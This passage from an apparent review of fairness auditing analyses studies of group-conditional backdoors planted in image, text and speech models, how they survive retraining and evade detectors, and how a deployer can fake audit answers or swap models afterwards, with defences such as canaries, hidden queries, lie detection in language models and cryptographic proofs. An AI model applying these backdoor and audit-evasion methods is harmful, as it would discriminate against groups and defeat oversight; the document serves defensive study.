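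After two further rounds of training, the triggered gap was still between 28 and 33 points, depending on which of three updating methods the hospital used. All three leave most of the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, the most common method, the model was right on 62% of the triggered images of women and 93% of those of men. Luo and Shu also adapted earlier backdoors by Zheng and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues to the same setting. These produced larger gaps at first, of 64 and 56 points, but the gaps shrank to between 6 and 10 points.

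Luo and Shu report accuracy above 95% and a gap below 1.5 points on clean images after the hospital has trained the model twice. At release, the model's accuracy on clean images was 79% and the gap was 8.4 points in favour of women. A hospital that audited the model before adopting it would probably have noticed. All three backdoored models had gaps of 8 to 9 points at release, so the images may have caused the gaps rather than the tampering. A comparison with an honestly trained model would settle this, but Luo and Shu give none.

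The final test was also small. The published percentages fit a test set of 77 images of women and 133 of men, which would give the clean gap a standard error of about three points. The 0.6-point gap measured for LoRA is therefore compatible with a true gap of about six points. The triggered gap of 31 points is more than five standard errors from zero, so there is much stronger evidence that the backdoor survived than that it was stealthy.

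The backdoors were less stealthy with other models and data. The table shows results after two further rounds with LoRA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and women were again the target group.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean gap (points) | Triggered gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 96.2 | 1.9 | 30.9 |
| HAM10000 | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 54.3 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
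| HAM10000 | DeepSeek-VL, 1.3 billion | 81.0 | 9.6 | 69.8 |
| CelebA | LLaVA, 7 billion | 64.5 | 7.1 | 27.0 |
| CelebA | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 48.8 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| CelebA | DeepSeek-VL, 1.3 billion | 73.0 | 5.7 | 22.6 |

The clean gap in the first row is 1.9 points, although Luo and Shu elsewhere give 0.6 for what appears to be the same model. They also write that a gap of 5.7 points would typically fail a fairness audit. By that standard, four of the six models would fail on clean images alone. Some are also too inaccurate for anyone to want to use. On chest X-rays, the backdoored model reached only 56% clean accuracy after two rounds, with a triggered gap of about 14 or 15 points.

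Luo and Shu write that they poisoned part of the training data "at each stage", which fits poorly with the attacker they assume. If this includes the hospital's own rounds, the attacker had access that the threat model rules out, and fresh poison could have renewed the backdoor. Luo and Shu may mean only the attacker's simulated updates. The two earlier backdoors faded, which supports that reading, because fresh poison should have preserved them too.

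The backdoor was also much weaker on images from a different population. On skin photographs from Argentina, Luo and Shu found a triggered gap of only 5 to 12 points. They suggest that further training on data unlike the attacker's may disrupt the backdoor more than training on similar data.

### Replaying old data

A model that learns new tasks tends to forget earlier ones. Experience replay counters this by mixing some of the earlier data into each new round of training. Luo and Shu found that replay strengthened the backdoor, and the triggered gap reached 71 points after two rounds. They explain that the model learned the backdoor early, so a method that protects early learning also protects the backdoor.

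This explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is unclear. Luo and Shu compare the 71 points with 58 to 69 points for the other updating methods, but their main results for the same model and data give 28 to 33 points for those methods. Depending on which figures are right, replay either added a little to the gap or more than doubled it. Luo and Shu also do not rule out that the replayed data contained poisoned examples, in which case it would be unsurprising for replay to strengthen the backdoor. Replay also had a visible drawback, since the clean gap rose to 5.6 points.

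### How well the backdoors were hidden

In all three studies, the data used to measure clean fairness contained no triggers. The experiments add evidence that a group-conditional backdoor can be planted without changing the model's ordinary behaviour very much.

A backdoor can somewhat change a model's fairness on clean inputs. Xue and colleagues measured demographic parity on clean comments and found a gap of 14.3 points for the classifier without a backdoor and 18.5 points for the backdoored one. They describe the two gaps as similar, but a difference of four points would matter in an audit of loans.

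An auditor who knew the trigger could probably detect a 50-point gap between the groups with only twenty triggered inputs from each. Hiding the backdoor therefore relies on the auditor not knowing the trigger and, unlike with the signature-based backdoor, nobody has proved that searching for it is infeasible.

Many backdoor detectors try to find the trigger by looking for a small change that pushes all inputs of one kind towards the same answer. They often miss group-conditional triggers, which move only some of those inputs. Xue and colleagues tested two such detectors on 50 clean and 50 backdoored text classifiers. With ordinary backdoors, the detectors classified 94% to 99% of the models correctly. With group-conditional backdoors, they caught only 6 and 9 of the 50 backdoored models, and their overall accuracy fell to 54% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

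A defender who suspects discrimination can search for a trigger in each group separately. Zheng and colleagues modified a detector to do this and classified 50% to 60% of the models correctly, with almost as many false alarms as correct detections. Xue and colleagues classified 70% correctly, but they tested only 20 models, and random guessing would score at least that well about 6% of the time. Both were first attempts by the researchers who designed the attacks. They show that simple adaptations of existing detectors were not enough, but not how well a purpose-built detector would do.

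Luo and Shu tried two defenses, one that filters suspicious examples out of the training data and one that prunes neurons from the model. Neither removed the backdoor completely, though pruning cut the triggered gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points in one test. The filter would be of limited use to a hospital that had downloaded the model, because the attacker would have kept the original training data. Luo and Shu did not test any detector that searches for a trigger.

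### Groups and access in the experiments

The groups in these studies are simpler than those in an audit of real decisions. The image studies divided people by sex, age or skin tone, which a model can often infer from a photograph. In the text study, the groups were topics. Xue and colleagues put a news story in the target group if it contained certain words connected with Asia. A filter that passes abuse of Jewish people harms them, but that does not show whether it treats Jewish applicants unfairly.

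None of the three studies used loan applications or similar records. A bank's classifier might have to infer ethnicity from a name and an address, and these experiments don't show that it could learn to combine such weak clues with a trigger. The task would presumably be easier if the form stated the applicant's group.

The attacker's access to training is realistic enough. Zheng and colleagues and Xue and colleagues needed only part of the training data, and Luo and Shu assumed full control, which a bank gives an outside trainer. Even without access to training, an attacker may find something to exploit. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, altered photographs of faces so that an existing filter for explicit images responded differently to Black and white people, and its responses identified the person's group with up to 86% accuracy. The attack relied on associations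 the filter had already learned.

Access at the moment of decision is harder to get. In the three studies of group-conditional backdoors, the researchers themselves added the trigger to the test inputs and did not test how it might reach real applicants.

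## The case that harm to a group must leave traces

If no feasible test can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, the backdoored classifier must treat ordinary applicants almost exactly as the honest one would. Any planted discrimination against a group then has to come from applications that contain a trigger, so it matters how triggers get into real applications. Somebody or something has to put them there, and the bank's records will include the resulting refusals.

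### A limit on how far the gap can move

Let $h$ be the honest classifier and $\tilde h$ the backdoored one, and let $\delta$ be the probability that they disagree about an ordinary applicant. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the two groups' shares of all applicants. The disagreements divide between the groups, so $\delta = \delta_0 + \delta_1$, where $\delta_0$ is the probability that an applicant belongs to group 0 and the classifiers disagree about that person. Within group 0 they disagree about a fraction $\delta_0/q_0$ of applicants, and the group's approval rate cannot change by more than that. The same reasoning applies to group 1. The demographic parity gap $d$ therefore satisfies

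$$\bigl|d(\tilde h)-d(h)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\delta_0}{q_0}+\frac{\delta_1}{q_1} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{\min(q_0,\,q_1)}$$

If the two groups are the same size, a trainer who wanted to widen the gap by 15 points would have to change the decisions on at least 7.5% of ordinary applications, or about 150 of the auditor's 2,000. The same limit applies to the accuracy gap, because a classifier's accuracy changes only where its decisions change.

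Yan and Zhang (2022) prove this inequality in *Active Fairness Auditing* to show that an auditor who has learned a close copy of a company's model can measure the gap on the copy. Goldwasser and colleagues do not apply the inequality to undetectable backdoors. That step is an inference from their 2022 definitions.

The inference is most direct for the signature-based backdoor. Nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Drawing ordinary applications at random is a feasible search, so it must almost never find one, and $\delta$ must be negligible.

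The white-box constructions need a slightly different argument because the trainer changes the random numbers, so the backdoored classifier has no exact honest counterpart. Even two honest training runs with different random numbers would disagree about some borderline applicants. But an auditor can feasibly measure the parity gap on a large sample, so for the backdoor to stay undetectable, the gaps of backdoored classifiers must follow almost the same distribution as those of honest ones. For the deeper networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, the distributions of backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance. This guarantee is stronger because it holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It also limits the trainer more, because even an audit of unlimited size could not find much extra harm to ordinary applicants.

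A trainer who accepts less than cryptographic secrecy can hide more harm, especially to a small group. If the trainer only keeps the overall approval rate within one point of the honest classifier's, the approval rate for a group that makes up 5% of applicants could fall by 20 points, and anyone who saw only the overall rate would miss it. New York's auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if its share is below 2%. For a group just under that threshold, changing one decision in 500 overall could move the group's approval rate by ten points.

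### Who could supply the triggers

Someone who altered applicants' files before they reached the classifier, such as the dishonest broker or software supplier mentioned earlier, would have to know or guess which applicants belonged to the target group. They would also have to keep altering files for as long as they wanted the discrimination to last.

A trainer who also supplied the software that turns forms into numbers could automate the job. But the software and the classifier would then be a single system, and the limit on the gap applies to that whole system. If the software routinely altered the target group's forms, an auditor who submitted ordinary forms where real applicants submit theirs would see the lower approval rate. An auditor who fed numbers straight into the classifier would bypass the alteration and miss the lower rate, so where a test begins can matter more than how many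 cases it includes.

Applicants could also bring in triggers themselves by paying for approval. In the earlier example, this gave one group a four-point advantage. With 1,000 decision records from each group, an audit would detect the difference a little under half the time. It would need about 2,300 records per group to detect it four times in five. The scheme is also weak because every applicant who pays knows it exists, and because the bank will lose money on some loans it should have refused.

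The remaining possibility is a naturally occurring trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives as examples a certain combination of words in a sentence and a car of a rare colour, and specifies that only a small subset of inputs should have such a feature. Researchers call these semantic backdoors and have studied them less than backdoors with added triggers, according to *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026).

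A natural trigger can be as specific as one person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can tamper with a speech model's training but never alters the audio it later receives. With the transcription model Whisper, the person's ordinary speech set off the backdoor in 90% of recordings new to the model, compared with 1.7% for other speakers. With another model, Parakeet, the figures were 97% and zero.

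However, the tampered models also transcribed other people less accurately. On a set of recordings not used in the training, Whisper's error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, and Parakeet's from 9.2% to 10.3%. A third model, the smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni, produced the attacker's chosen output for about a quarter of those recordings. Krčo and colleagues compared each model with its original version, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the additional training rather than the backdoor. A customer who kept the original model for comparison would still notice the change.

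One speaker is a tiny share of a speech model's users, so this result is consistent with the limit on the gap. A trigger shared by a whole group, such as an accent, would be much easier to measure, as would a common surname or postcode.

A natural trigger can escape the limit if it becomes common only after the audit. $\delta$ depends on who applies, and the auditor's test cases represent past applicants. Suppose the trainer knows that the bank will soon open a branch in a neighbourhood where most residents belong to the target group, and trains the model to respond to the new branch's code. No past application contains that code, so any test set drawn from past applications will show a gap of zero. Once the branch opens, every application from it will activate the trigger, and within months the bank's own records will contain plenty of evidence of the harm.

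### Altering a quarter of the target group's files

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the classifier approves 60% of each. Someone with the key alters a quarter of the target group's files so that the classifier refuses them all. The group's approval rate falls to 45%, since the classifier still approves 60% of the other three quarters.

A test-set audit will miss this 15-point gap in approval rates no matter how many cases it includes, but the gap is visible in the bank's decision records. With 1,000 records from each group, it is nearly seven standard errors from zero, and even 170 per group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The ratio of approval rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test.

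A more cautious attacker could alter fewer files. Altering one in 20 would open a gap of three points and lower the ratio only to 0.95. An audit of 1,000 records per group would detect that gap a little over a quarter of the time. But records accumulate, and with 10,000 per group the same gap would be more than four standard errors from zero. To stay hidden for years at a bank that audits all its decisions, the attacker could affect only a few people in the group.

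### A rare feature among ten million applicants

A small effect on a rate can still harm many people if the classifier makes enough decisions. Suppose ten million people from the target group apply to lenders that all use the same classifier. One in 1,000 of their files contains some natural feature, and the classifier refuses all of these while ignoring the feature in other groups' files. That makes 10,000 refusals, of which about 6,000 are wrongful, meaning that an honestly trained classifier would have approved the loan.

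The group's approval rate falls only from 60% to 59.94%. If the groups are equal in size, $\delta$ is 0.0003 and the formula allows a change of at most 0.06 percentage points, exactly the change that occurs. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an auditor would need about ten million decision records from each group, or every record there is. Even then, any slight difference in the two groups' finances would hide the change.

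This backdoor does not meet the cryptographic definition of undetectable, which counts a test on ten million records as feasible. The discrimination stays hidden only because a large enough audit is expensive and the auditor doesn't know the feature. Someone who learned the feature could run ten of the target group's files that contain it through the classifier. An honest classifier would refuse all ten in only about one of every 10,000 such tests.

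An auditor can sometimes avoid needing a huge sample by choosing test cases more carefully. Yan and Zhang note that plain sampling needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to measure the gap to within $\varepsilon$. For some simple families of classifier, an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. But this relies on the auditor knowing which family the model belongs to. A malicious trainer who adds a hidden rule to a simple classifier takes it out of that family, so the guarantee no longer holds.

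### Subgroups that nobody listed

The applicants whose files contain the rare feature are a subgroup of the target group, and they suffer severe discrimination that hardly affects the group's average. The auditor would easily find this discrimination by comparing their approval rate with everyone else's, but has no reason to single them out.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example of how averages can hide harm to a subgroup. In a population where race and sex are independent and evenly split, a classifier approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It therefore approves half of each race and half of each sex. Separate audits by race and by sex would find nothing wrong, although the classifier refuses every Black woman and every white man.

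The obvious remedy is to check combinations of attributes, as New York's rule does for sex and race. But the number of combinations grows very quickly, and thirty yes-or-no attributes produce about a billion. Kearns and colleagues point out that the main obstacle is the computation needed to find which of these subgroups the classifier harms. Data is less of a problem, because the sample needed to estimate all the rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

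Searching for a harmed subgroup is provably equivalent to a known problem in learning theory called weak agnostic learning. If a classifier treats some subgroup differently, then knowing who belongs to the subgroup helps to predict the classifier's decisions. The auditor is therefore looking for a rule that predicts those decisions better than guessing does. The problem is "agnostic" because there may be no rule under consideration that predicts every decision, and "weak" because a small advantage over guessing is enough. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method solves it in every case, even when each subgroup is just a combination of yes-or-no attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) adds that the problem remains hard even if the auditor only has to say whether a harmed subgroup exists.

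These results concern the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for harmed subgroups in a data set on crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, and found that it worked well. Standard training had harmed those subgroups by accident. A malicious trainer might choose a subgroup that is harder to find, although the trainer controls only the classifier's decisions, not who applies. Whether control over decisions is enough to create a hard case with realistic loan applications is an open question.

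Two features of their method limit its use against a rare natural trigger. Their auditor examines only protected attributes, such as race and sex, so it would not consider a subgroup defined by a phrase in the application or by the applicant's bank. They also weight harm by subgroup size, multiplying a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes if the product stays within a tolerance for every subgroup. The subgroup with the rare feature makes up 0.05% of all applicants and its approval rate is 60 percentage points too low, so its product is 0.0003. It would pass at a tolerance of 0.01, while the group with a quarter of its files altered would score 0.0375 and fail. Kearns and colleagues need some such weighting because nobody can reliably estimate a tiny subgroup's approval rate from a sample.

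### Decision records and missing group labels

An audit of decision records catches the altered files only if the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Some never collected it, others have inconsistent records, and some of the people being assessed decline to provide it.

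Auditors then often estimate group membership from a proxy, such as surname or address. Suppose the proxy puts 20% of each group in the wrong category, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. When a quarter of the target group's files have been tampered with, the true approval rates are 60% and 45%, but the auditor would measure 57% and 48%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the four-fifths ratio rises from a failing 0.75 to a passing 0.84.

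*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that a weak proxy for group membership can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that audits based on estimated race can hide real disparities or produce false ones, depending on whom the proxy misclassifies. An alternative in *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) is to combine separate data sets, such as a bank's own records and public statistics, and work out which levels of unfairness are consistent with both. This avoids guessing each person's group, but the resulting range may be too wide to show whether anyone has tampered with the files.

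An attacker who alters files may not know the applicants' ethnicity either, and might also have to rely on surnames and addresses as a proxy. The harm would then fall on everyone the proxy identifies, and an auditor who used the same proxy would measure all of it.

A gap in the decision records proves little by itself, because a classifier that nobody tampered with may still approve fewer applicants from a group with lower average incomes. A disagreement between two audits of the same classifier is stronger evidence of tampering. If the test-set audit shows no gap and the decision records show a 15-point gap, then either the real applicants differ from the test cases or something happened to their files. The bank can find out which by looking at the files.

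### Checking the files and testing the live system

To find altered files, the bank can compare what applicants submitted with what the classifier received. This takes little work. If someone has altered a quarter of the target group's files, a random sample of 20 of them has a better than 99% chance of including an altered one. If the share is one in 20, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. The bank must keep the original forms where the suspected party cannot change them, and must be able to distinguish alterations from the normal rounding and recoding of data. If a broker altered a form before the bank received it, the comparison won't reveal the change unless the bank also checks with the applicant. The comparison also can't detect a natural trigger, because nobody has altered the file.

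A matched-pair test sends the live system two applications that are identical except for the applicant's group. If the attacker handles the target group's application in each pair like any other file, about 15% of the pairs will end with that applicant refused and the other approved. With fifty pairs, the chance of at least six such results is nearly four in five. If chance alone decided which applicant lost, all six would go against the target group only once in 64 times. The test fails if the pairs avoid the route the attacker uses, for example because the tester applies directly instead of through a broker. Lenders also check identities and credit histories, so a tester cannot easily invent applicants.

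A variant of the same idea works on stored applications and could expose the rare feature. The auditor takes the target group's refused applications, changes only the stated group and runs them through the classifier again. Of the target group's four million refusals, the 6,000 wrongful ones, or about one in 670, would become approvals. Rerunning 2,000 refused applications would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful refusal, whereas comparing approval rates requires ten million records. The hardness results of Kearns and colleagues do not rule this out, because their auditor only observes decisions and cannot change an application and rerun it.

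The shortcut works only if the auditor can change the applicant's group and nothing else. This is easy if the form states the group. If the classifier infers the group from name and address, the auditor has to change those, and even a classifier with no planted bias might change its decision because of the new address. If the bias were triggered only by another feature, one common in the target group and rare elsewhere, changing the group would reveal nothing.

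### Pooling individual complaints

People who have suffered discrimination may suspect it before any auditor does, but one refusal proves very little. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose collecting complaints in a database and running a statistical test after each new one. The test flags any group whose share of complaints exceeds its share of applicants by a chosen factor.

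They tried this on 2019 mortgage decisions from three of the largest American lenders, defining harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They had no real complaints, so they simulated them under several assumptions about who would complain. With the factor set at 1.2, their preferred version of the test raised its first alarm after 400 to 640 complaints on average. With the factor at 1.8, it took between 4,600 and 16,400. At the lower setting, the first group it identified had been refused in this way about 1.7 times as often as the average applicant.

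The result depends on how readily different groups complain. Suppose a group's share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of applicants, but its members could be up to 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm. Dai and colleagues can then conclude only that the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. A target group that distrusts the bank or does not know about the database may complain too little for the harm to be noticed.

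Whether the test raises an alarm also depends on who complains. In the example of the altered files, the target group makes up half of all applicants and 58% of all refusals. If everyone who was refused complained, the target group's share of complaints would be 1.16 times its share of applicants, below the factor of 1.2 needed to raise an alarm. Suppose instead that only well-qualified applicants complain when refused, and that the classifier normally refuses 10% of them. Altering a quarter of the target group's files raises the refusal rate for its well-qualified applicants to 32.5%, so the group accounts for 76% of complaints. That is 1.53 times its share of applicants, so the test would eventually raise an alarm.

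Such an alarm would not show that anyone had planted the discrimination. Dai and colleagues found large disparities in ordinary mortgage decisions, with no suggestion of a backdoor, so a planted disparity could easily be mistaken for an ordinary one. The bank would still have to check the files or rerun the applications to find the cause.

Complaints are least useful for detecting bias against people with the rare feature. These people do not know what they have in common, and the database can group them only if it records the feature. Dai and colleagues tested 115 groups defined by sex, race and age, and left out any that made up less than 0.1% of applicants. The subgroup with the rare feature is half that size. Even if somebody included it, a rough calculation from their method suggests that the test would need tens of thousands of complaints to identify it. The test also finds larger groups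 sooner than smaller ones that are equally harmed.

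## The case that the audit procedure is the weaker point

In the audits described so far, the auditor is assumed to see the classifier's real answers. That assumption is reasonable when the bank is the victim of a dishonest trainer. But a bank that wants to hide its own discrimination doesn't need a backdoor or a key, because it runs the classifier and controls what the auditor sees. It could give the auditor false answers or replace the classifier after the audit. Most research on cheating in audits concerns this kind of dishonest deployer.

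Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), so companies often know when one is under way. The paper cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025, in which Japanese regulators searched Meta's public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than Meta's users did. The case did not involve discrimination, but a company could respond to a fairness audit in the same way.

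### Changing the classifier after the audit

An audit establishes how a classifier answered a certain set of queries. Yan and Zhang point out that the company can afterwards switch to any other classifier that gives the same answers to those queries. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate $\hat d$ of the parity gap would remain accurate after any such switch:

$$\max_{h\,:\,h(S)=h^*(S)} \bigl|\,d(h)-\hat d\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

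Here $h^*$ is the audited classifier, $S$ is the set of queries, and $h$ ranges over the classifiers the company might use instead. Random sampling estimates the current gap well but does not meet this condition. If a group has 2,000 members and the auditor queries 1,000 of them, the company can later decide the other 1,000 cases however it likes and could change the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

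Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room an audit of $B$ cases leaves. Let $N$ be the number of decisions the company would change if nobody were watching, namely the favoured group's refusals and the other group's approvals. The auditor can fix at most $B$ of these, so at least $N-B$ remain open to change. Each change widens the gap by at least $1/s_{\max}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. Whichever cases the auditor picks, the company can therefore widen the gap by at least

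$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

or by nothing if $B$ exceeds $N$. When the groups are equal in size, the best possible choice of cases holds the company to exactly this amount.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 applicants, 5,000 in each group, and the audited classifier approves 60% of both. The favoured group has 2,000 refusals and the other group has 3,000 approvals, so $N$ is 5,000. After an audit of 2,000 cases, the bank can still open a gap of $(5{,}000-2{,}000)/5{,}000$, or 60 points. Even this assumes that every query checks a decision the bank wants to change. Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor who must take equal numbers from each group and whose sample must reflect the classifier's true gap to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of two points, the bank can still open a gap of almost 80 points under their formula. With a million applicants, 2,000 queries would hardly restrict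 the bank.

These figures assume an extreme case, in which the company can use a classifier that memorises the audited cases and behaves arbitrarily on all others. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks on three data sets, the gaps they could open were consistently smaller than the formula gives, because such models cannot change every decision independently. A company that opened a 60-point gap would also leave clear evidence in its decision records. Still, the formula shows that passing a test-set audit guarantees very little about later decisions unless something ensures that the company keeps using the classifier that passed.

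### False answers during the audit

The bank could instead keep its discriminatory classifier and change some of the answers it gives the auditor. Godinot and colleagues show that to bring a measured gap $d$ down to the tolerance $\varepsilon$, it must change at least

$$m = \bigl\lceil (|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min} \bigr\rceil$$

answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. Each changed answer moves that group's approval rate by $1/n_{\min}$. In an audit of 400 cases, with 200 from each group, two changed answers are enough to hide a gap one point above the tolerance.

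Hiding a larger gap is not much harder. Suppose the bank approves 60% of one group and 48% of the other, the auditor tolerates a gap of five points, and the test set has 1,000 applications from each group. The bank has to hide seven points, which takes 70 false answers out of 2,000. If the disadvantaged group contributes only 100 applications, seven false answers are enough. An audit is therefore weaker when a group is small, because the group's approval rate is easier to fake as well as harder to measure.

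### Comparing two sources

The false answers look like ordinary decisions, so the auditor cannot identify them from the answers alone. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect this kind of deception. It proposes adding a second, trusted source and measuring how well the two agree. With a better measure of agreement, the auditor needs fewer comparisons, and the paper derives how many are enough to detect what a single source would miss.

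In the bank's case, the second source could be the decision letters that real applicants received. The auditor submits some of the same applications as part of the test set and compares the answers. If 70 of the 2,000 answers are false, checking 85 randomly chosen cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction. The bank must not be able to recognise the cases the auditor can check, or it will answer those truthfully. The letters must also come from the same version of the classifier that is being audited.

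Godinot and colleagues use the same idea on a smaller scale. They add a few cases with known answers, called canaries, to the audit. If the company has changed $m$ of $n$ answers, the chance that $k$ canaries expose it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. Twenty perfectly disguised canaries would expose the bank's 70 false answers about half the time.

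### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor who can't obtain the company's real decisions may still know what sensible decisions look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this knowledge the auditor's prior. In their main method, it is a set of cases with known correct outcomes, such as past loans that people did or did not repay. The auditor measures the parity gap as usual, then counts how often the company's answers disagree with the known outcomes. If they disagree more often than an honest classifier's should, the auditor concludes that the company has changed its answers.

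If the company knows the auditor's prior, it can always choose answers that are both fair enough and accurate enough to pass. A prior built from a public data set therefore doesn't prevent manipulation, because the company can use the same data.

Even with a private prior, an auditor can be deceived. Classifiers make mistakes even when the company reports their answers honestly, so the auditor has to tolerate some errors, and the company can pass off false answers as ordinary mistakes. The 70 changed answers would raise the error rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits on census records, where the task was to predict employment, and on photographs of celebrities. The company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. They then varied the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. In one of four tests, which asked whether the person in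 a photograph was smiling, the gap the company could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew. In the other three, the company could still hide some unfairness in the largest audits.

The method is weakest when the known outcomes show no gap between the groups, which is also when discrimination is least justified. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the auditor then has no chance of detecting the best manipulation. Suppose both groups repay their loans equally often, but the bank's classifier refuses one group more often. When the bank adjusts its answers to look fair, it may also bring them closer to the true outcomes, so the auditor sees nothing suspicious.

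### Hiding which queries count

A company can easily fake an audit when it knows which cases the auditor will count. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides those cases from the company. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company runs its classifier on all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that prevents it from changing the answers later. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of the cases and retrieves those answers through private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts each request, and the company computes the reply from the whole table of answers without learning which one the auditor wanted. The auditor learns only the sampled answers, so the company reveals no more about its classifier than in an ordinary audit.

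The retrieval is fast. After setup, one request takes about a millisecond for a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds for an eight-gibibyte table.

Godinot and colleagues estimated the benefit by calculating how often canaries would expose a company hiding half its parity gap. They assumed 50 canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

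| Data and groups | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| Florida offenders, by race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit-card customers, by gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Social media posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests. A company that does not know the sample has to change more answers to be sure of passing, but the theorem behind the table gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. In all seven of the paper's tests, that number matches the number needed to remove the company's entire gap, although the company needed to hide only half. A rough calculation for the Florida data suggests that about 94 changes would give an 80% chance of passing, compared with the 156 assumed. The canaries would then expose the company about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than in an ordinary audit.

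The company also still knows the candidate set, so it can give false answers for every candidate in it. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the auditor could avoid sharing any candidates by having the company run its classifier on encrypted applications, but that this is usually much slower and may require changes to the model.

### How much access, data and computing power help

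An auditor who can look inside the model has another way to check the answers. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this access helps. They varied three resources: the depth of access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the neural network that acted as the auditor. They did this for three tasks, with 64 training runs for each combination of resources.

The first task was to estimate the parity gaps of the small classifiers described earlier. When the auditing network had at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Enlarging the auditing network from 500 to 200,000 parameters reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

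To test whether the auditing network could detect manipulation, they trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a company that sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite decision. The network's score was the probability that it rated a false response as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

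With only yes-or-no answers, the score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters the auditor had. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger network rarely helped. Adding these average gains to 0.5 gives a score of only about 0.69 with full access, although the best combinations did better.

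The third task was to detect lies in replies from four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the last hidden layer added 0.13 to the score, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without access to hidden layers but only 0.06 with it. The auditor scored higher with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and none (0.90), and it scored 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. A larger auditing network added at most 0.035. But the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the training data, and more data often lowered it.

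Goyal and colleagues conclude that data and computing power matter most for measuring fairness, while access matters most for detecting manipulation. An outside auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers can measure the bank's gap quite well if the answers are real, but needs more than those answers to establish that they are real.

The manipulation test is still far from a real audit. The classifiers were as simple as those in the first task, and the auditing network was trained on about 1,000 similar models with every false response labelled. No real auditor would have that data. The simulated company also passed on the substitute input's hidden-layer activity unaltered. A company that fabricated plausible activity for the original input would be harder to catch.

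### Proofs that the certified model is in use

Cryptography can tie a company to one model without revealing it. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early scheme. A regulator tests a model's fairness by querying it and then signs a short digital fingerprint of it. When a customer later asks for a decision, a cryptographic protocol produces one only if the company's model matches the signed fingerprint. The regulator and customers never see the model, and the company never sees the customer's data.

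Later schemes use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a code that hides the model but fixes it, so the company cannot substitute another one later. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, build an audit from these tools in three phases:

1. The company commits to its model and proves that the parity gap on a test set is below an agreed threshold.
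2. When a customer applies, the customer and the company exchange signed records of the application and the decision. The customer sends the auditor a fingerprint of the record, which reveals nothing about its contents.
3. The company proves that the gap across all real decisions is below the threshold. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's fingerprint.

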